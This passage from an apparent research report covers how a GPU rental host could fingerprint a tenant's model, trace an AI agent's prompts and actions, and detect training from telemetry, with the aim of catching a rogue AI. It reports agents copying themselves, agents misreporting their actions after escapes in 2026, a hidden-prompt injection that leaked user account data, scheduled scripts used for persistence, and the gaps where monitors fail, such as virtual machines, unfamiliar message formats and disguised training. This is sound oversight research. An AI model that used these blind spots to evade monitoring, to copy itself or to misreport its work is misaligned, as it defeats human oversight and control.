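| Pruning from 7 to 1.3 billion parameters, then further training | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.968 |
| Merging the weights of three similar models | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.937 to 0.964 |

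These pairs are all related, so a test that gave every pair a high score would appear to win as easily as REEF does. Zhang and colleagues did report low scores for unrelated models, averaging 0.24 against Llama 2 7B. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, got a very different result with a wider set of mostly newer models. They compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven families, giving 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, REEF classified every unrelated pair as related. The two weight comparisons made no such mistakes, but missed 8.3% and 6.1% of the related pairs.

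Tang and colleagues found two causes. First, CKA scores are too high when there are only 200 inputs and thousands of numbers per input. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, which fell to 0.001 after a standard correction. Second, training itself seems to make models' activations more alike. Seven separately trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another even after the correction, and the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when the researchers replaced the weights with random ones.

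Raising the cut-off wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap. One small Qwen3 model was slightly closer to a Qwen2.5 model than to its own instruction-tuned version. Tang and colleagues count the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models as unrelated, although Alibaba made both, so that error might be less serious than it looks. But a decoy operator using REEF with the usual cut-off could find a supposed parent for nearly any tenant's model.

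Tang and colleagues propose TrFP, which instead measures how activations change from layer to layer. It records how strongly each layer alters the activations, how this strength varies between neighbouring layers, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. TrFP classified all 770 pairs correctly and was stable under heavy fine-tuning and pruning. However, it requires running the model, whereas a weight comparison requires only the file.

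### A statistical test for shared ancestry

Even when heavy fine-tuning brings the scores in the table close to zero, a more sensitive comparison of the weights can still detect a model's ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the two models had started from separate random weights.

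Each layer has thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. The test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. Paired units usually have the same position in both models if the models share an ancestor, and their positions are unrelated if they don't. The test measures how well the positions agree in each layer, converts the result into a p-value, and combines the p-values across layers.

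Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 7B and Llemma, which the table lists with 700 billion tokens of further training. The p-values for Llama 2 and its descendants were too small to represent in a computer's usual number format. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2 70B. For Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same layer shapes as Llama 2 70B, the p-value was 0.57, which is no evidence that the two are related.

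This test assumes that nobody has deliberately reordered the units. A second version drops that assumption by running both models and comparing pairings from two parts of the same layer, which any reordering should affect equally. This version no longer guarantees exact p-values, but they were spread evenly between 0 and 1 for 141 unrelated pairs of models, as they should be, and were close to zero for every related pair. It still identified a model after the researchers had retrained one of its layers from scratch.

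The second version can also compare individual layers. Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This could help a host whose tenant has split a model between several machines. A host holding only ten middle layers could compare them with the layers of known models, and would probably not need the rest to identify the model.

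### Using these tests on a tenant

A decoy's operator doesn't know which parent to test for, so it needs a library of candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool with 37 base models. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 GB, takes about two minutes and doesn't need a GPU. It chooses which weights to sample using only the tensor's role, layer and size, so it samples the same positions in two models with the same tensor shapes.

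The tool was tested on 15 modified models whose publishers had documented the parent model. For all 13 that counted towards the score, it ranked the right parent first among eight candidates. It also had no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs. The other two models were cases it wasn't designed to handle. One was a copy quantized in a format it couldn't fully read, for which it returned no verdict but still ranked the true parent first. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, which was made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported no match because the layer counts differed.

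Quantization is only a small obstacle to identifying the parent model. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. But rounding the weights to 4 bits changes them about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the host may be able to identify the parent but not tell whether the tenant has trained it further.

The host can also estimate the proportions in which a merged model combines its parents. If the model is a 60/40 average of two parents, each weight the host samples is roughly 60% of one parent's value plus 40% of the other's, so the host can solve for the proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for a merge whose author had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. However, two of the parents were so similar that the tool did not certify the model as a merge. The method also needs a list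 of possible parents. When the true parent was missing from the list, the tool spread its share across older ancestors.

Three further limits affect how an operator should read a result:

- Shared ancestry has no direction. Thakur and Khoury's test gives the same score whichever model comes first, so a host needs dates or other records to tell a parent from a child or two siblings.
- Merely belonging to the same product line may not show up. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared over 110 pairs of models and found that earlier weight-based methods recognised models with a common base, but often confused different sizes from one series with unrelated models.
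- Methods built for text may not carry over. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they were much worse at identifying models that also handle images.

These methods mostly start from a file. If the tenant has deleted or encrypted it, the host has to examine the system's memory instead. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that recovers a model and the Python code that implements it from a snapshot of a running system's memory, then compares them with a library of known models. The tool identified the correct base for all 21 models tested, including Llama 3, even when up to 83.3% of a model was customised.

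That result depends heavily on the code. In the worked example, an image-recognition model scored 0.98 against its base on code and 0.82 on structure and weights. A company that trained its own weights using Llama's published code might therefore also match Llama, so the operator would still want to compare the weights. The tool is also designed for workloads that use a common AI framework and run without hardware memory encryption.

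### Unpublished and stolen models

The model an operator would most want to recognise, such as a stolen copy or a rogue AI's own weights, may have no public version. Every method so far needs a reference to compare against, and the host has none for an unpublished model.

If the host finds no match, it can still read the architecture, count the parameters and rule out descent from the models in its library. Suppose it finds 400 billion parameters, an unfamiliar tokenizer and no known ancestor. That would be unusual on a marketplace where people mostly run public models, and the model could be stolen. But it could also be private, since many companies train their own models and rent GPUs to run them. The host's library could also be missing the parent, or the tenant could have altered a public model in a way the tests can't handle, as with SOLAR.

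If a laboratory publishes small models and keeps a large one private, the host might be able to link the large one to its maker by comparing it with the small ones. Chen and colleagues measure the overall size of the weights in each layer and compare how it changes from layer to layer. This separated different sizes of the same series from unrelated models much better than earlier methods did. But they tested only open models, and a laboratory may well train its private models differently, so at best the host would learn which laboratory to ask about the model.

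Talking to the model is less useful for identifying it than it sounds. Developers often train a new model on an older one's answers, a process called distillation. The new model can pick up the older one's style, and sometimes call itself by the older one's name, without inheriting any of its weights. Tests based on weights correctly treat the two as unrelated. Outputs can also make related models look unrelated. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two independently trained models did. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes identification from outputs as much less reliable than identification from weights.

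In practice, only the developer can confirm that a model is its own. The host could ask the developer without sending the weights. A hash is enough if the copy is exact. If it isn't, the host could send a fingerprint like Bin Adil and Aamir's, which is about 1.5 MB, and the developer could sample its own model at the same positions. Zhu and colleagues' first test would suit a developer well because its protection against false matches depends on how the developer trained its own model, not on anything the suspect's owner did.

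Some developers may also have trained their models to give a particular response to a secret trigger. *ImF* (2025) distinguishes these injected fingerprints from natural ones, which arise from ordinary training. A host can't look for a trigger it doesn't know, but a developer could supply the trigger and the expected response for the host to try on the suspect model.

This would also give the host some protection against a developer that is mistaken or dishonest. Tang and colleagues note that conventional fingerprints are vulnerable to false ownership claims, and a company might prefer to deny that anyone had stolen its model. HuRef offers a different safeguard, in which the owner turns its model's fingerprint into a picture and publishes it with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the owner computed the picture honestly. If laboratories did this for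 their private models, a host might be able to check for a likely match before contacting anyone.

### What a saved copy would add

If the hashes of the tenant's weights match a public model, the host gains nothing by keeping a copy, because it can download the same file. If the tenant has fine-tuned the model, a copy may be the only evidence of what the tenant changed. The host could run the copy and its parent model on the same questions to see whether the tenant's version is better at hacking or refuses fewer harmful requests. Whether the host may lawfully keep a copy is a separate question.

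A copy of the model also allows tests of its internals, which can reveal things that queries miss. In *AI Psychiatry* (2024), Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues recovered 30 models from main and GPU memory and reran them on another machine. In one experiment, they tested traffic-sign classifiers, some of which had a backdoor that made them misread signs with a small mark. The models were about 95% accurate on ordinary signs. A test that used the recovered weights found every backdoor, with four false alarms, in about an hour and a half per model. A test that could only query the models took roughly two days per model and found none.

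That is encouraging, but the largest model they recovered had 94 million parameters, about 1/750 the size of a 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers were also looking for a precise fault, a mark that reliably causes one wrong answer. A goal such as avoiding shutdown is much vaguer, and no established test can find one in a language model's weights.

The copied weights also contain no record of what the model did on the machine, because inference doesn't change them. The key-value cache does hold traces of recent text, but it is separate from the weights and disappears when the server stops.

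An AI agent's goals depend on its instructions as well as its model's weights. Palisade's Qwen agents copied themselves because of a prompt, and the models in Anthropic's Siren tests mostly stayed in their sandboxes once their instructions described the rules. The host can test offline how a model responds to invented instructions. But to learn what this tenant's agent was doing, the host needs the agent's actual instructions, notes and commands. These are in the agent program, which may be on another computer.

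## Can the host follow what an AI agent is doing?

An AI agent's program and model work in a loop. The program sends the model prompts that each combine instructions, the conversation so far and any saved notes. The model's reply may include a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command, open a file or fetch a web page. The result goes into the next prompt.

Each turn an agent takes leaves text and actions that a host could record. The text consists of prompts, replies, tool calls and results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes a full record of a tool call as the tool the agent chose, the arguments it passed, the output it got back, and how that output affected what it did next. The host can copy the first three, but has to infer the last. The actions are the processes the agent starts, the files it reads and writes, and the network connections it opens.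 A host that records only the actions may see that a script ran without knowing why. The text may give the reason, but the host still needs the actions to confirm that the script ran.

### Records that agents keep themselves

Many agent programs record their own activity in files. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. They ran it in a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The most useful files were the session transcripts, which contained the conversation, the model's written reasoning and every tool call. Other files held the agent's persona, long-term memory, keys for model providers and a schedule of tasks to run without a human prompt. A decoy's operator would want to read that schedule early to learn what the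 agent is set to do.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps transcripts. According to Anthropic's documentation page *claude directory*, it writes anything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output, to a plaintext file on disk. It deletes these files after 30 days by default. Only the operating system's file permissions protect them, and those don't restrict the administrator of a container host. The host might therefore be able to read a whole session by opening one file.

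However, the tenant controls these records. Users can turn off Claude Code's transcripts, and an agent that can edit files can usually edit its own history. A host that wants a record the tenant can't change has to make one itself.

### Copying the text before encryption

An agent that uses a remote model normally sends its prompts over TLS, the encryption that protects secure websites, so anyone who intercepts the network traffic gets only scrambled data. But the agent program first produces each prompt in plain text, then usually passes it to a library such as OpenSSL to encrypt. The library also decrypts the replies. Because the host controls the kernel underneath the program, it can copy the text as it enters or leaves the library, without breaking the encryption.

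*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring tool built on this idea. The tool uses eBPF, as Falco does, and needs no changes to the agent. One set of probes attaches to the encryption library's functions for sending and receiving data, and captures the prompts and the model's replies, which the paper calls intent. A second set runs in the kernel and records actions, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to another computer. To limit the data, the kernel discards events that don't come from the agent or its descendants.

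AgentSight then has to work out which reply led to which action. It uses three signals:

- Process ancestry: the tool keeps a family tree of processes, so it can trace a command back to the agent through several intermediate programs.
- Timing: it looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply.
- Matching arguments: it checks whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the action.

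Suppose a model's reply contains a request to download a file from a certain address. A fifth of a second later, the agent program starts a shell, which starts a download program with that address as its argument. The timing, the chain of processes and the address all link the download to the reply, so the host can be fairly confident that the reply caused it. Any one of these signals would be weaker evidence alone, because a busy agent may do several things within half a second and may use the same file name many times.

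Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a project 0.4% longer, an average of 2.9%. Three runs are few for an agent that may approach a task differently each time, but the slowdown is clearly small. A tenant would have trouble telling it apart from the ordinary variation between rented machines.

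The AgentSight paper also tests whether the joined record could expose an attack. In the test, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt tricked the agent into reading the machine's list of user accounts and sending it to an outside server, as if this were a normal step in the build. The tool captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model analyzed the merged record and concluded, with high confidence, that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated task.

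A decoy's operator would hope to find this kind of contradiction, which would be less clear from the text or the actions alone. But this example was a single staged attack, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model would flag a harmless agent. Their other two cases involved inefficiency: an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and a team of six coding agents held one another up by locking shared files.

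### Actions that happen much later

AgentSight's signals work best when an action quickly follows the model's reply. They work less well when an agent schedules a command for the next day, or leaves a note that changes what another agent does next week. An AI trying to keep itself running would probably do both.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by labelling each chain of events. It reads text at the encryption library, and when it recognises a new prompt, it gives the process that sent the prompt a number as a label. Any process that this one starts inherits the number, as does any file it writes and any unrelated process that later opens the file. Network connections carry labels in a similar way. The kernel keeps the labels, so they remain after the agent exits, and the tool doesn't have to infer causes from timing.

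If an agent labels a file that many programs read, that label could soon spread to most of the machine. To prevent this, AgentLoupe starts a new chain with each independent prompt and records a link to the old chain instead of merging the two.

Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler, which isn't a descendant process of the agent, later ran the script, which opened a connection through which an attacker could send commands. AgentLoupe used 165 log entries to trace the connection back to the original request. In the second, one session wrote an instruction into a file that agents read when they start, and a later session followed it and ran an unwanted command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

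On tasks like those in the AgentSight tests, with five runs each, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time taken to explore a repository, 8.0% to writing code and 7.7% to compiling. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same machine. AgentLoupe's extra slowdown comes from passing the labels along. With that turned off, it compiled the project 0.1% faster than with no monitoring at all. That difference can only be noise, and it gives some idea of how precise these figures are.

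The case for AgentLoupe over AgentSight is based mostly on how the two tools work. Bao and colleagues explain convincingly why AgentSight should lose track of a scheduled script, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe wrongly attaches a label or misses one.

When a decoy rents to one tenant at a time, everything running in the container, including the scheduler, belongs to that tenant. The host can record every process in the container and doesn't need labels to know whose script it was. Labels would still help establish which instruction, perhaps given days earlier, led to the script.

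A host can also follow an agent's actions without reading any text. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only processes and files, using similar rules for passing on a mark. The tool slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. When a marked process ends, the tool also marks the process that started it, even if no data passed between them, so a mark means only that a process may have been involved. The tool does not try to recover the agent's intentions. This approach could suit a host that isn't willing or allowed to read a tenant's prompts, although file names can also reveal a lot.

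### What the host gets from each workload

How much of this a decoy could use depends on which parts of the system the tenant has put on the machine.

| Workload | Text | Actions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and agent | Prompts and everything the model writes | Commands, files and connections on the machine | What happens on other computers the agent contacts |
| Model only | Prompts and everything the model writes, including tool calls | None directly; results appear only as text in later prompts | Whether the agent program did what the text describes |
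| Agent only | Prompts and whatever the model's provider sends back | Commands, files and connections on the machine | Any reasoning the provider withholds |

When the model and agent run on the same machine, as with Palisade's Qwen copies, the host can observe both the agent's intent and its actions. But AgentSight and AgentLoupe might need changes to work there. Two programs on one computer often exchange text unencrypted because it never leaves the computer. In that case, probes on an encryption library would capture nothing. The host could instead copy the text from the machine's internal network traffic, which is easier than intercepting TLS. The evaluations of both tools used agents whose models ran on a company's servers, so neither tested running the model and agent on the same machine, as a self-sufficient rogue AI would be most likely to do.

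These tools were built for the agent-only case. That case hardly needs a GPU, so a tenant has little reason to rent a GPU host for it.

In the model-only case, the host can read the model's request to run a command, but another computer runs it. The result usually comes back in the next prompt, so the host can follow the agent's work as the agent program reports it. Most agent programs resend the conversation with every request, because the model server doesn't keep it between requests. A request late in a session can therefore contain most of what came before, unless the program has replaced the older parts with a summary. The host can't verify what the agent program sends, and the program could leave things out.

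A host that didn't copy the requests as they arrived may still find some of them afterwards. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, ran ten prompts through each of three popular programs for running models, on both Windows and Linux, and then searched the disks:

- LM Studio had saved all ten prompts and replies, with times and settings. It also keeps a separate history of requests from other programs, which is what an agent would send.
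- Ollama had saved every prompt that a person typed at its command line, but not the replies. It didn't put requests from other programs in that history, though its server log can include their text if the user has turned on detailed logging.
- llama.cpp saved no prompts of its own. Those in the start-up command survived in the command history, while those typed during an interactive session left nothing on the disk.

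An agent that uses Ollama or llama.cpp could thus leave almost no text on the disk, but the host would probably find plenty in memory. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a unique code in each prompt, searched the model server's memory after it had replied, and found 13 or 14 plaintext copies of each prompt. When 12 users took turns on one server, a single memory snapshot at the end still contained prompts from 11 of them.

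The server makes these copies during ordinary processing, when it unpacks the request, when it inserts the prompt into the model's chat format, and whenever the text outgrows the memory set aside for it. It then releases the old memory without erasing it. A patch that erased some of the copies reduced the recovered text from 10.8 MB to 3.4 MB, but that text still contained the prompts of 11 users. These tests used small models and software meant for personal computers. Neither Murtuza nor Ibrahim and colleagues tested vLLM, which a tenant with a large model is more likely to run. A busy server would also presumably overwrite old prompts sooner.

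### Unfamiliar programs and virtual machines

The host has to find the encryption library before it can copy text there. Claude Code and programs based on Node.js, a common platform for running JavaScript, have their own copy built in, so a probe on the system's shared library misses them. According to the documentation for *agentsight 1.0.29*, a current version of eunomia-bpf's AgentSight, the tool now searches for these built-in copies automatically. It also works on agents in Docker containers, which is how most tenants on Vast.ai would run them.

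The tool can't read Cursor, a popular AI code editor, this way. The file containing Cursor's encryption code lacks the labels that would help the tool find the right functions, and Cursor's messages are in a compact binary format that the tool doesn't interpret. eunomia-bpf relies on Cursor's own session files instead, so the host again has to trust the tenant's records. AgentLoupe has a similar weakness because it recognises prompts by keywords typical of OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats. Messages from an agent program that an AI had written for its own use might contain none of these keywords. The host would still see the program's actions and could search its memory for text, but it would lose the clear link between the two.

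Virtual machines are a bigger obstacle. Each one appears to the host as a single process (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026), so an eBPF program in the host's kernel can't attach a probe to an encryption library inside it. The host could install AgentSight in the guest, but the tenant controls the guest and could find and remove the tool.

This already affects many agents. *Tide* (2026) reports that the big agent platforms put each agent in its own microVM, a small virtual machine, because containers don't isolate customers well enough. The agent program, its files and the commands it runs are inside the microVM. A decoy's operator can avoid the problem by renting out containers, as long as the tenant accepts them.

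For virtual machines, the host can fall back on introspection or on Argus, the monitoring software for NVIDIA's BlueField card. Argus doesn't collect prompts, so the host sees an agent's actions but not the intent behind them. NVIDIA also describes using Argus to learn how a container normally behaves and raise an alarm when it deviates. This works for software that does the same thing every day, but an agent can leave different traces from the same input because the model chooses its tools afresh each time, as Gruber and Hilgert point out.

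NVIDIA (2026) has since proposed putting the card on a machine's only network path to the model, where it can monitor an agent's requests from outside the machine's software. The design pairs the card with OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes under rules the owner sets. This makes sense for a company supervising its own agents, but a decoy's tenant would bring its own agent program, and that program's requests to an outside model would probably still be encrypted when they passed through the card. If the model ran on the same machine, the requests wouldn't pass through the card at all.

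### Getting through the text

A host that captures everything soon has more data than a person can read, especially if an agent works for a week. AgentSight recorded 521 events during one short build task, and the six coding agents produced 3,153 even after merging.

Both AgentSight and AgentLoupe therefore pass the record to a second language model to check for signs of danger. In the scheduled-script case, AgentLoupe's reader gave the highest threat level in the test, with a confidence of 0.95. The model estimated that confidence itself, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured its accuracy as a reader. Zheng and colleagues also mention problems with delay and cost, which they reduce by running the reader in the background. Background analysis is fine for a decoy, whose operator mostly wants to understand the tenant, but it may be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

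Error rates for this kind of reader are hard to find. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports the nearest figure, from a test of OpenShell. Over twelve sessions, agents sought permission to change a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their proposals and wrongly approved one, which a separate rule-based check then blocked. That is a good result, but deciding whether to grant a specific request is much easier than judging whether a week of mixed activity belongs to a rogue AI. The figure also leaves out wrong refusals, and the equivalent on a decoy would be suspecting innocent tenants.

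The reader can also be misled by the text it reads, a weakness that the reviewer in a company's own system shares only partly. Nearly all of that text comes from the tenant, including web pages the tenant's agent has visited, and any of it could contain instructions that mislead the reader. The hidden prompt that fooled the coding agent in the AgentSight test might also fool the model checking that agent. The operator should check the events a reader cites before acting on its verdict. This takes a few minutes for a merged record of 37 entries.

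### What the agent writes and what it would do

AgentSight's term "intent" is slightly too strong, because the probes capture only the agent's instructions and what the model writes about its plans. Models can be wrong about what they have done, or give a false account of it. After the escapes of 2026, NVIDIA noted that some of the agents involved had misreported their actions. A host that records both the text and the actions can catch some false reports. For example, if the agent reports that it has deleted a file but the kernel events include no deletion, the operator knows the report is false.

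The host can't check a stated motive against the kernel's record in the same way. An agent might write that it is copying a model to a second machine as a backup, and the record would show the copy, but the agent could be following a person's orders or trying to survive a shutdown. Gruber and Hilgert say the central question in investigating an agent is how its actions compare with what its user asked for, knew or intended. The instructions on the machine can answer part of that question if they are complete and a human wrote them. In a rental, though, the user may have given the order elsewhere, before the agent opened the account.

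Even an honest and complete record covers only the situations the agent met. An agent that serves a chatbot for three days may never have a reason to resist its operator, so the record shows little about whether it would. The host's operator could test a saved copy of the model with the captured instructions, changing one thing at a time, which is a better test than using invented instructions. In the agent-only case, there is no model on the machine to copy, so the host's operator has only the behaviour it observed.

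## What do power, memory use and traffic reveal without reading content?

A host that can't or would rather not read its tenant's files and prompts can still take measurements from the machine the tenant uses. Calculations draw power and heat the chip, a model occupies memory, and messages to other computers cross the host's network. Engineers call these measurements telemetry, and cloud companies routinely collect many of them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists energy use, network bandwidth and the volume of data entering and leaving among the figures that providers already record to maintain their equipment. Some providers also record how busy each GPU is. Providers don't collect customers' code or data for this purpose, because that would violate the customers' privacy.

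### Why training uses more energy than inference

A language model processes each token in a forward pass, which multiplies the numbers representing the token by the model's weights. This takes roughly two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Inference needs only the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. For both passes together, Seferis and Fist use the standard estimate of 6N operations per token for a model with N weights. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token for inference and 420 billion for training. On the same hardware, training uses roughly three times as much energy for the same number of tokens.

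*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical limit on what a tenant can hide, because ordinary training can't skip the backward pass. But the host doesn't know how many tokens the tenant has processed, so it can't tell from energy use alone whether a GPU that used one kilowatt-hour trained on some text or ran inference on three times as much.

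Another possible clue is how many operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training setups on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. They concluded that a snapshot isn't enough and that the host has to look at how the readings change over time. Training repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, often thousands of times, while the load from inference depends more on when requests arrive.

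### A classifier that reads nine gauges

Rahman and Tajdari read nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, processor clock speed, memory clock speed, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the tenant's work.

They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were neither, including cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulations. They then divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, used these statistics to decide whether the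 GPU was training a model. On runs it hadn't seen before, it got these results:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows it classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Precision | Share of the windows it labelled "training" that really were | 97.4% |
| Recall | Share of the training windows that it labelled "training" | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate | Share of the other windows that it wrongly labelled "training" | 3.06% |

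The precision depends on the mix of work. Training made up 62% of the runs, so the same classifier would be less precise for a host whose tenants mostly run inference. Two other results are encouraging for a decoy's operator. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy as 30-second ones, and when the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work. The classifier was much less reliable when trained on only one GPU model and used on another, especially when trained on a consumer card and used on a data-centre one. An operator with a single gaming PC would therefore do better to train it on examples from that PC's card, or on Rahman and Tajdari's pooled data, than on recordings from another machine.

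The researchers disguised nearly half of the training runs as something else. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. In the last round, they designed disguises with full knowledge of how the classifier worked. The classifier detected 43% to 87% of this training when it hadn't seen that kind of disguise before, and all of it once it had trained on examples. A decoy's operator can partly avoid this problem by not publishing its classifier, which a regulator might find harder to do.

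The tests left out some common workloads, including data-processing pipelines and model servers with many simultaneous users. A marketplace tenant might well be running such a server, so accuracy could be lower on a marketplace than in the tests. All the tests ran on single machines with up to eight GPUs.

The bigger limitation for finding a rogue AI is that the classifier only distinguishes training from inference. Palisade's self-copying Qwen agents only ran inference, as a company's chatbot does, so the classifier would put both in the same category. The host could use it to detect that a tenant had started changing a model's weights, but not to determine whether an AI was modifying itself or a student was fine-tuning a small model for a course.

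### Who controls the readings

Most of this research is for regulators, who need to monitor computers they don't own. The owner could send false readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's scheme needs three protections: readings that nobody can alter at the source, a signed channel to carry them, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that tamper-resistant readings of this kind don't exist yet.

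A decoy's operator mostly avoids the problem of tenants falsifying GPU readings because it owns the machine. In a container rental, the operator reads NVML from its own driver, and the tenant can't change what the driver reports without breaking out of the container. With GPU passthrough, the operator loses this advantage because the host can no longer read NVML.

The host can still put a power meter between the machine and the wall socket. Rahman and Tajdari did this with an ordinary smart plug on a desktop PC, collecting 13,571 pairs of readings. During undisguised work, each extra watt that NVML reported corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the plug. The plug also registered CPU work, which NVML doesn't measure. So the meter is a reasonable substitute for NVML's power reading, but they didn't test a classifier that used the plug without the other eight signals. On a machine with several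 tenants, the plug would measure only their combined power.

Another approach does not require trusting any reported reading. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send the GPU puzzles and time its answers, which take longer when the GPU is busy with something else. On an H100, a matrix-multiplication puzzle took an average of 2.3 seconds on an otherwise idle card, 3.0 seconds alongside a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 3.8 alongside one with 7 billion and 4.7 alongside one with 72 billion.

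They also fill part of the GPU's memory with random data and send queries that the GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still there. In their test, the random data took up 60 GB of the card's 96 GB. The 72-billion-parameter model needed 48 GB, so some of the random data had to move to the computer's main memory, and the answers became noticeably slower.

The delay doesn't reliably indicate a model's size, though. With another type of puzzle on an older card, a model that used 12 GB of memory slowed the answers less than one that used 2 GB, because the two relied on different parts of the chip. Monfared and colleagues also set no threshold for deciding that a GPU is in use and give no error rates, so their method is hard to compare with Rahman and Tajdari's.

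A decoy's operator has little reason to use these puzzles. In a container rental, the operator already has better readings, and with passthrough it can't run anything on the tenant's GPU. The puzzles also take computing power or memory that the tenant has paid for. They may be more useful to tenants, who could use them to check that nobody else is secretly sharing their GPU.

### How much computation, and how big a model

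The host knows which GPUs it has rented out and for how long, so it can calculate the most work the tenant could do. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so eight of them can do about 1.5 × 10²¹ in a week. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 7 billion = 42 billion operations per token, so the tenant could train it on at most 36 billion tokens that week. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, which would take the same machine at least 55 weeks. The host can therefore rule out some projects without taking any measurements, but it can't rule out fine-tuning, which needs far fewer tokens.

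Energy use gives only a rough estimate of how much computation a tenant ran. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100 used from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a 25-fold range. Most of the difference came from the number format, with lower-precision formats using less energy. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two depending on the values of the numbers. A host that knows the total energy but not the format could therefore be wrong about the amount of computation by a factor of ten or more.

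The estimate gets worse if the tenant is trying to mislead. Kimpson and colleagues considered an auditor who knows what work a customer has declared, can verify its number format and has a perfect power meter. They calculated that, in the worst case, the customer could still hide between 0.41 and 1.16 times as much computation as the whole machine could do in the same period at the declared precision. With all the further restrictions they considered combined, the upper limit fell to 0.059, but one of those restrictions requires observing the chip's clock speed in a way that no outside auditor yet can. A decoy's host knows less than this auditor, because its tenant doesn't declare any work.

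Performance counters, which record what the chip does during each small GPU program, can reveal more about a model's size. The number of operations in each matrix multiplication depends on the width of the model's layers, and the number of multiplications depends on the number of layers. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to check models without seeing their weights. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the method identifies families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. The documentation for the code, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes a narrower use, testing whether a model's size is at least, or at most, what somebody claims. This could show, for example, that a company is serving a smaller model than its customers are paying for.

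These figures aren't directly comparable with the 98.2% for NVML, because separating kinds of inference is a different task from detecting training. Wave's method would suit a decoy better in principle, since a rogue AI is likely to be running inference. But Rahman and Tajdari report that collecting the counters increases running time by 1,200% to 5,300%. Even at the low end, a two-second reply would take 26 seconds, which any tenant would notice.

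### Destinations, volumes and timing

The host usually carries the tenant's network traffic. Encryption hides the contents of the messages, but the host can still see which addresses the tenant connects to, how much data goes each way, and when. It can often see website names too, because many programs look them up and send them unencrypted before the encrypted part of the connection begins. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, adds that the opening messages of a connection have patterns, known as JA3 and JA4 fingerprints, that characterise the software library the program uses.

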